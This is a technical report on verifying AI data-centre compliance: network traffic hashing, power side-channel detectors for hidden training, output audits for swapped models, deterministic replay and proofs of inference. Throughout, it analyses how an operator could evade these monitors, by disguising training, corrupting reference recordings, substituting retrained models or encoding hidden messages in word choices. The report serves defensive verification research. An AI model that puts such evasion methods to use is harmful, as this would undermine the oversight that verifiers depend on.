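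The hashing is at an earlier stage. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a lab notebook from an engineering company that works on AI verification, describes an attempt to hash traffic at 400 gigabits per second. Modern AI data centres use links of this speed and faster between racks.

Amodo first worked out how long the hashes need to be. If there are $N$ possible hashes, two different packets will share one after an average of about

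$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi N}{2}}$$

packets. A 400-gigabit link can carry up to 595 million of the smallest packets per second. With 64-bit hashes, the first coincidence would come after about nine seconds. With 128-bit hashes, it would take more than 1,000 years.

The engineers then sent artificial traffic from one server to another, with no tap on the link. The receiving server hashed the traffic using a 32-core processor. With 1,500-byte packets, a common maximum size, it kept up with nearly the full 400 gigabits per second using every hash function except BLAKE3. With 9,000-byte packets, which AI data centres often use for large transfers, it kept up using BLAKE3 as well. With packets of 512 bytes or less, it couldn't keep up using any of the hash functions. At the smallest sizes, even the sending server couldn't generate enough traffic to fill the link.

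BLAKE3's slowness matters because the faster functions, SipHash and AES-GMAC, fit the gateway design less well. They use a secret key and are secure only against someone who doesn't have it. The operator would need the key, because it recomputes every hash to make sure that the verifier's processor isn't leaking secrets. It might then be able to find false data that matches a recorded hash. BLAKE3 needs no secret key. It is also faster on larger inputs, so hashing packets in groups, as the gateway would, should reduce its speed disadvantage.

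An ordinary server may be enough at the edge of the 10,000-chip data centre. The data centre's replies come to about 15 million small packets per second, and Amodo Design's server hashed about 32 million larger packets per second with the faster functions. But Amodo considers a whole server per east-west link unlikely to be acceptable where a verifier has to cover 10,000 links or more. It also tried a processor built into a network card, which would take up less space but reached only about 162 gigabits per second. Amodo concluded that some plans will probably need FPGAs or custom chips, and left an FPGA prototype for future work.

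Cankaya and colleagues calculate from published circuit designs that hashing 410 gigabits per second with SHA-3, which, like BLAKE3, needs no secret key, would take only about 13% of a mid-range FPGA. They have not built their gateway, but they wrote a Python simulation that processed about 39 megabits per second. This was enough to test the logic but nearly 800 times too slow for the running case. They expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months.

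The warden is further along in development than the rest of the gateway. Researchers at Rice University built one from a programmable network switch that can handle 100 gigabits per second. But they designed it for an owner who trusts the device, and Cankaya says nobody has yet built a warden into the fixed circuits of an FPGA, which would be harder to tamper with.

In mid-2026, Amodo was still investigating whether optical splitters work reliably at data-centre speeds, which will determine how soon anyone can install taps on the storage network and between units. It regards defining exactly what to hash as the most important open problem. Servers can divide the same data into packets differently each time, so an honest operator who kept the data but not the packets might be unable to reproduce a hash.

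The supply of optical switches would limit a worldwide system. Sampling between units requires one switch for every 256 chips, or 39 in the running case. In April 2026, Cankaya estimated the world's stock of AI chips as equivalent to about 15 million H100s, which would need roughly 58,600 switches. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023 and, according to one forecast, will make just over 50,000 in 2029. Cankaya therefore expects a verification system to begin with taps at the edge, add storage taps within about a year, and extend to the links between chips over several years.

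## What power and current measurements show and miss

A chip draws power when it trains a model, even if it sends no data through a tapped cable. A power meter can therefore detect work that every network tap would miss, including a job small enough to fit on a single chip. But the meter reduces everything the chip does to one changing number, and very different computations can produce the same number.

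Most of the energy goes into switching circuits between 0 and 1. Engineers approximate a chip's power as

$$P = \alpha C V^2 f + P_{\text{static}}$$

where $f$ is the clock frequency, $V$ is the voltage at the circuits, $C$ is their total electrical capacitance, $\alpha$ is the share of that capacitance that switches in a given cycle, and $P_{\text{static}}$ is what the chip draws even when nothing switches. The voltage in the supply cable hardly changes, so the current through it rises and falls with the power.

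Training and serving use the chip's circuits differently. In each training step, the chip runs data through the network, works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the first pass, and then updates the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found the update the easiest part to recognise. They expect memory speed to limit the update, so that the arithmetic circuits are briefly less active. A chip that serves customers never updates the weights. Its arithmetic circuits are busy while it reads a prompt, then spend much of their time waiting for memory while it writes the reply.

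### Compute accounting with physical measurements

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do compute accounting with sensors outside the chip. All of them assume that the verifier has already confirmed the declared work by other means.

The simplest is to count the hours in which chips were active, for example with an electricity meter on each server, and compare them with the hours that the declared work should have needed:

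$$\text{chip-hours accounted for} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per chip-hour} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak performance that useful work achieves. It can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the quality of the software.

The 10,000 chips supply 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the verifier overestimates the time that the declared work needed by 5% of that total, the operator can hide 12,000 chip-hours, equivalent to 500 chips running all day. An operator could create an error almost this large by improving its software from 40% utilisation to 42% without telling the verifier, which would free about 11,400 chip-hours a day.

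Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to assume high utilisation. But an honest operator with mediocre software then can't account for all its hours and looks guilty. They suggest that the verifier could help such an operator reach the assumed efficiency. In an agreement between rivals, that would mean handing over technology.

Another approach is to estimate the number of operations from the energy used, without counting hours. The last is to check that each chip's power pattern over time looks like a declared workload. Researchers tested both in 2026 and got very different results.

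### How much work fits under an energy reading

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much hidden computation an energy reading can rule out if the operator is trying to cheat. They concluded that it can rule out little.

The energy used per operation is not fixed. On an NVIDIA A100, it ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mainly on how many bits the chip used for each number. The values of the numbers also mattered, since multiplying by zero switches fewer circuits. Even with only 16-bit numbers, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

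A verifier who sees only the total has to accept any reading that honest work could have produced at the expensive end of the range. If the declared work was actually cheap, the operator can spend the difference on something else. Let $h$ be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, $e_{\text{hi}}$ and $e_{\text{lo}}$ the highest and lowest cost of a declared operation, $e_{\text{cov}}$ the lowest cost of a hidden one, and $w$ the uncertainty about the chip's idle power, spread over its full capacity. The hidden work, as a share of capacity, is then at most

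$$\beta = \min\left[\frac{h\,(e_{\text{hi}}-e_{\text{lo}})+w}{e_{\text{cov}}},\ \gamma(1-h)\right]$$

The left-hand limit comes from spare energy and the right-hand one from spare time. The factor $\gamma$ is 2 if the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, which the A100 processes twice as fast at its rated peak. With $e_{\text{cov}} = 0.51$ and $w = 0.13$ picojoules, the two limits meet at $h = 0.42$, where $\beta$ is 1.16. So in the worst case, the meter can't rule out an amount of hidden work greater than the declared work the chip could do at full speed.

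This is an upper bound, and it assumes that every factor favours the cheater as much as possible at once, which may be impossible. For a lower bound, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The most they hid was 41% of the chip's capacity, while the declared work took up about 22%. If the same fraction held across the 10,000 chips, the operator could hide work equivalent to the full capacity of 4,100 chips. This estimate is rough because Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to extend the bound from one device to a facility. Operators can hide less work in a busy data centre, since a chip fully occupied with declared work has no spare capacity.

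The verifier can narrow the range by running the declared work on its own hardware and measuring the energy it uses. This lowers the upper bound to 0.34, but only if the verifier also knows how fast the operator's chip was running, because higher speeds need higher voltages and more energy per operation. A power meter doesn't measure that speed, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no method for doing so that a verifier could deploy today. If the speed is unknown, the bound stays at about 1. With further assumptions about what kind of work the operator would hide and about the idle power of a chip that is already warm, the bound falls to 0.059.

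A 5% error is therefore close to the best case they could construct. It also helped that the measurements came from the A100's own energy counter. A meter on the cable would add its own calibration error and might pick up losses in the power supply and cooling.

### Kimpson's test of declared workloads

The pattern of the current over time contains more information than the total. Scher and Thiergart suggested that an inspector could record a chip's power draw while reviewing the code to check that the chip is doing approved work. Afterwards, the inspector would only have to check that the chip's power draw still looked like the recording.

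Kimpson tried this on a single NVIDIA H200 NVL. He clamped a Rogowski coil around the GPU's auxiliary power cables and sampled it about 200,000 times a second, collecting 23.4 hours of recordings from 62 runs. The AI work used one small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was processing prompts, generating replies and sitting idle.

The method has four steps:

1. Cut the recording into five-second windows and describe each with 25 numbers that capture the rhythm of the current rather than its size.
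2. Fit a statistical model to windows of declared work only. It gives each new window a score for how unusual it looks.
3. Set a threshold that 5% of the windows in a separate set of declared recordings exceed.
4. Raise an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

The statistical model was fitted without any examples of training, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson then ran it continuously over a day of recordings he had set aside. These contained 188 usable episodes in which hidden training shared time with declared serving, the shortest lasting about five seconds. It detected all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

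These results are strong for such a simple sensor, but several details qualify them. The median delay excludes 47 of the 188 episodes because an alarm was already on when they began. The 99.9% comes from recordings that Kimpson used while developing the method. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68 and prohibited work between 0.66 and 0.71, so the margin was thin. None of the disguises adapted to the detector, though a determined operator's would.

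An alarm means only that the chip did something that wasn't on the list of declared work. The monitor was in alarm almost all the time while the chip ran undeclared non-AI test programs, such as repeated multiplications of large tables of numbers. It also flagged a run that performed the steps of training but discarded every update.

### Who supplies the reference

Everything depends on the recordings of declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference. He damaged them in several ways to see what would happen.

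When the reference left out a declared activity entirely, the monitor's failure was easy to notice. With only reply-writing in the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle.

The monitor did much worse when the reference recordings included training. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold, detection of one disguised run fell to zero. In another test, he added about four minutes of training to the recordings that the statistical model learned from, and the monitor missed every window of a full training run. It raised no extra alarms on declared work in either case, so the verifier would have had no warning. A mistake can have the same effect. When idle time was in the threshold recordings but not in those the model learned from, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

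A verifier can test for silent failure by having the chip run known training and checking that the alarm goes off. This test exposed the monitor with the misplaced idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training. It did not expose the 90 seconds of training in the threshold recordings, because undisguised training still set off the alarm more than 99% of the time. The test has to resemble the disguise the verifier is worried about, and the verifier may not know what that disguise is.

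The coil's readings are external, but if the operator supplies the reference, the verdict is only as independent as that reference. An inspector who reviews the serving code still needs evidence that the chip ran that code, and nothing else, during the recording. If this evidence comes from the operator's software or the chip's attestation, the verdict depends on the system being monitored. Kimpson compares the reference to the template in warhead inspections, where the hard part is showing that the reference warhead is real.

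Baker and colleagues suggest recording the declared work on hardware that the verifier controls. This removes the operator's influence, but it works only if the recordings also apply to other chips. Kimpson and colleagues found that energy use on four A100s agreed to within 2–3%, so recordings may carry over between chips of the same model. Detectors seem to transfer less well. When Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's detectors from their published recordings and applied them to his own recordings, one classified every window of prompt-reading as training, and the other missed one disguised run. His measuring equipment differed from theirs, which may explain part of this.

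A short reference recording doesn't stay reliable, even on the same chip. Comparison with references from about four minutes of reply-writing flagged 29% of the reply-writing on other days. Kimpson recommends recording over several sessions, and a verifier would have to witness all of them.

### Alarms across 10,000 chips

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a rate of about 0.11 an hour. If 10,000 chips each had a coil and the rate held, inspectors would receive about 1,100 false alarms an hour.

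One alarm is far too few to estimate the true rate precisely, however. If alarms occur independently at a constant rate, observing one gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.025 to 5.6 for the expected number. Over 8.8 hours on one chip, that corresponds to about 29 to 6,300 alarms an hour across the data centre.

The estimate is weaker still because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one alarm came from an idle period. The monitor raised no alarms during the 28 minutes of declared serving on Kimpson's test day, but that period is so short that the 95% upper bound is 6.3 alarms an hour for one chip, or 63,000 an hour for 10,000 chips. This bound is the more relevant figure because the operator in the running case declares that all the chips serve customers.

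The verifier would need about 30,000 chip-hours of declared work without any alarm to show with 95% confidence that the whole data centre would produce less than one false alarm an hour. The 10,000 chips could supply that in three hours, but the verifier would have to know that none of them was doing hidden work during that time, which is the same difficulty as with the reference. The calculation also treats the chips as independent. They run the same software, so an update that changed the rhythm of the current might set off thousands of alarms at once.

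### Detectors that look for training

A detector can instead learn the difference between training and other work from many examples. Gargiulo and Kulp did this with the same type of probe on one H200 NVL, using 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their detector distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

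The researchers then recorded training under four disguises, which slowed it by between 28% and 69%. They fitted the detector to three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises but only 48–88% under the other. An extra rule raised this to at least 98%, but they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the result provides little assurance that the detector would catch training under a new one.

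In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine built-in GPU measurements, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine types of GPU. Their detector was 98.2% accurate. It worked almost perfectly on undisguised work from types of GPU it had not seen, but caught only 43–87% of work hidden by the hardest disguises that were new to it. The measurements come from the system itself, so Rahman and Tajdari say their result depends on hardware that stops the operator from forging them.

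A detector with 98% accuracy can still raise many false alarms. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 3.06% of the windows without training set off the detector. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 300 of the 10,000 chips at any given time. A verifier could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more training.

Putting a sensor on every chip also takes a lot of work. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard meters could measure a whole data centre, while precise readings for each chip might require altering the servers. Either way, inspectors would need to check for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

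Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether a single power meter for a whole building could detect AI training. Chips that train a model together repeat a cycle of computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the facility's power rises and falls at that pace. The pace drifts over time, and their method tracks it. In simulations, a meter that took two readings a second was enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods. With the strongest of eight disguises, training went undetected in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but in only 13% of day-long runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model.

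All the power data was simulated. The training run that the method had to detect used 90% of the computing power behind the meter, and the permitted background included several smaller training runs. In the running case, an operator who trained on 1,000 of the 10,000 chips would produce a much weaker signal, so the verifier would probably need meters on smaller sections of the data centre. Other machinery that cycles about once a second could also cause false alarms.

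### The exact model and input

None of these detectors was built to identify which model a chip was running, but power measurements do contain some information about this. *Energon* (2025) found that language models running on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, produced different power patterns depending on their number of layers and other design features. Power measurements might therefore reveal that an operator had replaced the approved model with a much larger one.

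A retrained copy of the approved model is a harder case because it has the same layers and does the same operations in the same order, only with somewhat different weights. Kimpson's recordings come from a single model design, so they provide no evidence that the coil would detect the swap. An operator could retrain the model to change its behaviour, and the current might still look just like the reference.

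The same is true of a customer's request. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) lists physical attacks that have recovered model weights and private inputs from ordinary processors, microcontrollers and several kinds of specialised chip, but none on data-centre GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp cite other attacks that recovered the design and weights of neural networks from physical signals, so better sensors may eventually extract more from a GPU too. That would help a verifier identify the model, but it would also give the operator a reason not to allow the coil on site.

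## How to check which model produced an output

A retrained copy of the approved model may draw the same current as the original, but it will eventually answer a request differently, so checking replies is a good way to detect a swapped model. If the operator keeps a fixed record of the request, the reply and the settings, a verifier can repeat the computation and check a single reply. A verifier who has only the text can only compare the two models' typical outputs over many replies.

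### Statistical tests on answers alone

Most research on answer-only tests concerns customers who pay for one model and suspect they are getting a cheaper one. A common way to save money is quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits per number. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues tested whether a customer could detect it. Asking the model didn't work, because models usually gave their family name and developer but answered questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. Classifiers trained on thousands of replies distinguished a quantised copy from the original no better than guessing, although similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time.

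Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a more systematic method, Model Equality Testing, in 2024. As Cai and colleagues describe it, the auditor sends the same prompts to the hosted service and to a trusted copy of the model, then calculates

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are replies from the service, $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the trusted copy, $k$ counts the positions at which two replies have the same token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs. If both sets of replies come from the same model, replies from different sets agree as often as replies from the same set, and the result is close to zero. To decide whether the result is large enough to be suspicious, the auditor shuffles all the replies into two random groups and recalculates the result, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give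 a result as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

The test often misses small changes. On the smaller models that Cai and colleagues tried, it detected an 8-bit quantised copy in fewer than 20% of trials, and usually in about 5%, which is how often it would wrongly flag an honest service. It did better on larger models but worse when the service sent only some requests to the quantised copy.

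Honest services also differ from each other. They choose their own temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words) and may add hidden instructions to every request. *API-TAIL* (2026), an audit method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate these harmless differences from substitution. The auditor gives each reply a score

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

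where $s_t$ measures how improbable the approved model finds token $t$, $H_t$ is the average improbability it would expect at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. Harmless settings shift the scores of all the replies together, so the auditor picks the temperature that centres the scores around zero. The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3, and compares the count with a limit based on 16 to 19 honest configurations.

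The company tested the method on 26 honest services that host two open models. False alarms occurred in at most 6.9% of audits. When a tenth of the replies came from another model, an audit of 200 requests detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than $0.16 in fees and a few minutes of GPU time. The company's version of Model Equality Testing, calibrated on the same honest configurations, detected nothing in the settings where the two methods were compared. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, *API-TAIL* never detected it when it supplied 10% of the replies, and detected it only 7% of the time when it supplied 25%. This failure matters a great deal here because, of all the substitutes, an earlier release is probably the most like a retrained copy.

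None of these tests can certify a single reply. A language model assigns some probability to almost any text, so the approved model could usually have written the same reply as an unapproved one. The tests work because small differences add up over many replies. If an audit flags a set of 200 replies and 20 came from a substitute, it doesn't identify which 20, because some replies from the approved model also score above 3 and some from the substitute score below it.

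Passing the audit is even weaker evidence about which model produced a particular reply. If the operator of the 10,000 chips sent one request in a thousand to an unapproved model, that model would write about 2.6 million replies a day, yet 200 random requests would all miss it 82% of the time. An operator who recognised the auditor's requests could also send all of them to the approved model.

### One request from commitment to comparison

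To check a particular reply, the verifier needs a record that the operator can't change afterwards. Cankaya builds his system around this idea, with one set of equipment to capture evidence and another to evaluate it later. Suppose a customer asks the model to summarise a lease:

1. The operator stores the lease, the summary and whatever else a repeat would need. This includes the random seed, a number from which the software generates all its "random" choices of words.
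2. The verifier receives a hash of the record, preferably from a network tap that the operator doesn't control.
3. Some weeks later, the verifier draws hashes at random, and this is one of them. The draw has to come after the commitment. Otherwise the operator could handle the chosen requests honestly and cheat on the rest.
4. The operator enters the stored record into a sealed environment, such as the three clusters that check each other inside the operator's building. A program there hashes the record again. If the operator has altered anything, the hashes won't match.
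5. The program checks that the hash of the weights is the approved one and runs the model on the lease.
6. The program compares the result with the recorded summary and reports only whether they match.

The verifier never sees the lease, the summary or the weights. If the operator can't produce the record, the check fails.

Checking a reply is faster than generating it. A chip generating text has to read the model's weights for every token, because each token depends on the one before. A verifier already has the finished text and can feed it through the model in one pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain in throughput at three to five times. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model with the help of untrusted computers, reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation.

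The verifier also needs to repeat only a small sample. If a fraction $f$ of the records is false, $n$ random checks catch at least one with probability $1-(1-f)^n$. With $f=1\%$ and $n=300$, that is about 95%. At other rates, the same confidence takes about $3/f$ checks, so 30,000 if one record in 10,000 is false. The 10,000 chips produce about 2.6 billion replies a day, so 300 checks would cover one reply in 8.6 million.

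Sampling is effective against what Cankaya, following Aumann and Lindell, calls a covert adversary, an operator that cheats only if it expects to stay hidden, so one failed check is enough to deter it. Sampling is a poor defence when a single reply could do serious harm, because 300 random picks would almost certainly miss it. However, a verifier who already suspects a particular reply can request its record, which no statistical test on answers allows.

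### Why an honest replay can give different numbers

Even if the operator is honest, the replay may not match, because the order in which a chip adds numbers affects how it rounds them. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds down to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 up to 101.

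A GPU's hardware fixes the order of addition within small groups of numbers (groups of eight on an A100). Software then combines the groups in a way that depends on the software version, the number of chips sharing the work and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip is handling at once. Batch size changes with demand, so the numbers for the same lease may be added in a different order at noon than at midnight.

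The differences are usually tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them in embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. Changing the batch size moved the results by about one ten-millionth with 32-bit numbers and one ten-thousandth with 16-bit numbers, but by up to 0.03 with one kind of 8-bit arithmetic. In a model that writes text, a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and everything after that word may change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different replies when run 1,000 times on the same prompt, even though it always picked the highest-scoring word.

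A verifier who demanded an exact match would therefore accuse honest operators, but if small differences are tolerated, a dishonest operator could run the model at a slightly lower precision, or choose between nearly tied words in a way that spells out a hidden message. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) adds that the operator could slip an undeclared request into a batch. This would take little extra time, because the chip has to read the weights for the declared requests anyway. The only trace in the declared replies would be a change in their rounding.

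Tolerance also makes sampling less effective. If the check catches a false record with probability $d$, then $f$ in the formula becomes $fd$. False alarms are a bigger problem. If 1% of records are false and the check wrongly flags 1% of accurate ones, a verifier who samples 300 records should expect about three false records and three false alarms.

It would then have to work out which mismatches came from cheating. Cankaya notes that a mismatch could also come from a software fault or a cosmic ray, and that an operator who can blame a malfunction has less to fear from being caught. Karvonen and colleagues report one such malfunction, a bug in Anthropic's service that prevented its models from choosing the most likely words and went undetected for weeks. Cankaya wants both sides to find the common causes of false alarms in advance and agree on how to investigate the rest.

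### Fingerprints and shared seeds

One way to tolerate rounding is to compare the numbers it affects least. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this with a fingerprint that the operator saves while the model is writing. After every 32 tokens, the software takes the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, because rounding distorts small values most, and packs them into 258 bytes. The verifier repeats the computation and compares the result with the fingerprint. It accepts the fingerprint if no more than 38 of the 128 values differ in rough size and the remaining differences are small on average.

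Ong and colleagues generated text on A100s and on RTX 4090s, a gaming card, and checked it on both, using three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters. Honest runs produced at most 20 mismatches across these GPUs, and at most 28 in a separate test with three versions of one software component. Using a different model produced at least 125 mismatches, and adding a hidden instruction to the prompt produced at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues set the limits after analysing some of the same results, so honest and altered runs might be harder to tell apart in new cases. The margin was small for 8-bit models, and they expect light retraining to be much harder to detect.

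TOPLOC adds little delay or data. Ong and colleagues measured a delay of 0.26 milliseconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. For the 10,000 chips, the fingerprints would come to about 10 terabytes a day, which is 3% of the size of the replies with their packaging.

But TOPLOC has a serious gap, because a fingerprint doesn't show that the approved model wrote the text. The operator could let an unapproved model write the summary, then run the finished text through the approved model and save the fingerprint from that run, and every number in it would be correct. Ong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, and Karvonen and colleagues regard it as a basic limit of any method that checks only the model's internal values.

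The random seed closes this gap. In the software that Karvonen and colleagues tested, the model gives every possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$, and the software chooses the token with the highest value of

$$\ell_i + T g_i$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is a random number that follows from the seed. A verifier with the weights and the seed can work out which token the model should have chosen. If the recorded token is a different one, the verifier measures how far it fell short of the highest value. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched, and the rest were usually near ties. An unapproved model couldn't write freely and still match this closely. The operator mustn't be free to choose the seed after seeing the request, though, because it could try one seed after another until the reply suited it.

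In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, run on A100 and H200 GPUs, this method, Token-DiFR, separated 4-bit copies from the originals almost perfectly with 300 tokens of text. It needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the model's memory of the conversation at 8-bit precision. When the verifier accepted results from both types of GPU as honest, the standard score couldn't reliably detect that the largest model was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, although other ways of combining the scores helped.

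A single 500-token reply is therefore long enough to detect a crude substitute, but not a subtle one. To detect subtle changes, the verifier has to pool several replies, so its conclusion again applies to the batch and not to any one reply. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values, as TOPLOC does, and needs only two tokens to detect a 4-bit copy. It can't check how the software chose the words, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

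### Reproducing every bit

A verifier that could reproduce a computation exactly wouldn't need a tolerance. One way to do this is to make every chip add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a software library that does this across different types of hardware. Any mismatch then means that someone's computation is wrong.

The rest of Verde is a procedure for determining who that is. Two parties run the same program, and a referee steps in if their results differ. In the usual form of this procedure, the referee compares the two computations at the halfway point to see which half contains the first disagreement, then keeps halving that part until a single disputed step remains. The referee then reruns that step. A computation with a billion steps takes about 30 comparisons. The procedure works as long as one of the two parties is honest.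 In a sealed environment, the two parties could be a cluster that the operator trusts and one that the verifier trusts, and the referee could be a very simple device.

A fixed order may slow the chips down. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one set of programs that give the same result at every batch size. At that rate, the running case would lose the output of 2,000 chips. But the Chinese company DeepSeek claims a minimal loss for the programs behind its V4 model. Two newer projects go further. *Vosti* (2026) describes an engine designed so that its developers can prove the model's scores depend only on the model and the text of the request so far. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) replaces rounded numbers with integers, which add up to the same total in any order. It got identical results on CPUs and GPUs but does not claim to match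 the speed of ordinary inference software.

In June 2026, Cankaya showed that the operator may not have to change its software at all. Standard inference programs gave exactly the same numbers every time, even on different copies of the same chip, as long as these conditions stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the weights, at the precision in use
- the way the chips divided the work
- the versions of all the software
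- the batch size at each step

Most of these rarely change, so the only new item to log at each step is the batch size, a single whole number. The exceptions were a few programs for compressed models that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. In the case Cankaya traced, switching to another program solved the problem.

The verifier doesn't need the same type of chip either. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary CPUs and imitates every rounding step of an NVIDIA GPU. He tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Like most language models, it alternates between attention layers, which relate words to each other, and feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. In tests with an open library of matrix programs, the emulator reproduced every value in a feed-forward layer on the A100, L40, L40S and H100, and every value in an attention layer on the A100. With NVIDIA's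 own library, it also matched the A100, L40S and H100, except on very short texts. At 100 tokens on the H100, 37.9% of the values in one operation differed.

Cankaya estimates that three large server CPUs could do the basic arithmetic for 3,200 checks a day, at 6,000 tokens each, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. For 32,000 checks of 100,000 tokens each, it would take 275 CPUs. He expects emulation to multiply both numbers by at least ten, to about 30 and 2,750. Thirty CPUs would be a trivial expense beside 10,000 AI chips, but 2,750 would not.

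The emulator is far from covering a frontier system. Most frontier models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found no operation that the emulator lacked, but he has not emulated any such model. He also tested only inference on NVIDIA chips. Training uses programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order more often than inference does.

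Exact replay is most useful for finding undeclared requests in a batch. When Cankaya replayed A100 work on an H100 without the emulator, he could detect a change in the attention software but not a change in batch size, because the difference between the chips masked the effect of batch size.

Even exact replay can miss an extra request. Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, sometimes gave identical results, and that batch size stopped mattering when the model read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. An operator who knew which batch sizes gave identical results could add a request without changing any bit of the results. Software that gives the same result at every batch size would make this easy, although it simplifies replay in other ways. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding varies with batch size.

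### Cryptographic proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier would not have to replay the computation. The operator commits to the model's weights, then proves that those weights produce the reply from the request, without revealing the weights. This would also remove the need for a sealed environment, so Cankaya keeps such proofs as an option in case they become practical.

At present, these proofs are far too slow. A system called zkLLM takes 986 seconds for one stage and 803 seconds for another to cover one pass through a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time to check the proof, while Karvonen and colleagues describe it as the time to produce it, so it is unclear which side would spend that time. Both groups extrapolate the two stages to 23 and 18 days for a 2,000-token reply. These estimates may be too pessimistic, since the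 operator could prove a single pass over the finished text rather than one pass per token, though that longer pass would take longer to prove.

Rounding is an obstacle here too. Most proof systems first translate the model into a form of exact arithmetic, which Ong and colleagues say reduces the model's quality and rules out fast inference software. The proof would then cover the translated model, which might produce a different word from the one the customer received from the GPU.

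Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, give up some certainty for speed. Their method checks a few random parts of the computation:

1. The operator records every intermediate value of the network and commits to all of them with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets it reveal one value later without revealing the rest.
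2. The verifier picks a random value $a_j$ in the output layer. The operator reveals it, along with all the values $a_i$ that feed into it.
3. The verifier checks that $a_j=\phi\left(\sum_i w_{ij}a_i\right)$, where the $w_{ij}$ are the approved weights and $\phi$ is a fixed function.
4. The verifier picks one of the $a_i$ at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the customer's request.

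Anchuri and colleagues first tried checking isolated values, but differences between models tended to appear only in the later layers, so random checks would often have missed them. Every path from output to input goes through those layers. If a false computation breaks a tenth of the paths, checking 29 sampled paths has a 95% chance of catching it, according to the sampling formula.

The operator can produce this evidence in milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof. In tests on image classifiers and a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the method detected models that behaved very differently from the declared one, and several attempts to forge the intermediate values failed. Those tests don't rule out a more sophisticated forgery. The formal guarantee covers only models whose behaviour differs substantially from the declared model's, which excludes a lightly retrained copy.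 Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, the method reveals some of the model's internal values, so an operator who wanted to protect its weights might insist on a sealed environment instead.

### Re-execution and chip-signed certificates

Either re-execution or a certificate signed by the chip can show that the approved model turned this lease into this summary. To accept a certificate, the verifier has to trust the chip's maker, the signing key, the agreed program and the machine's protection against physical attack. In return, every reply can have a certificate, and nobody has to keep the lease or reopen it. But an operator who extracted a signing key could sign any number of false certificates that would look valid.

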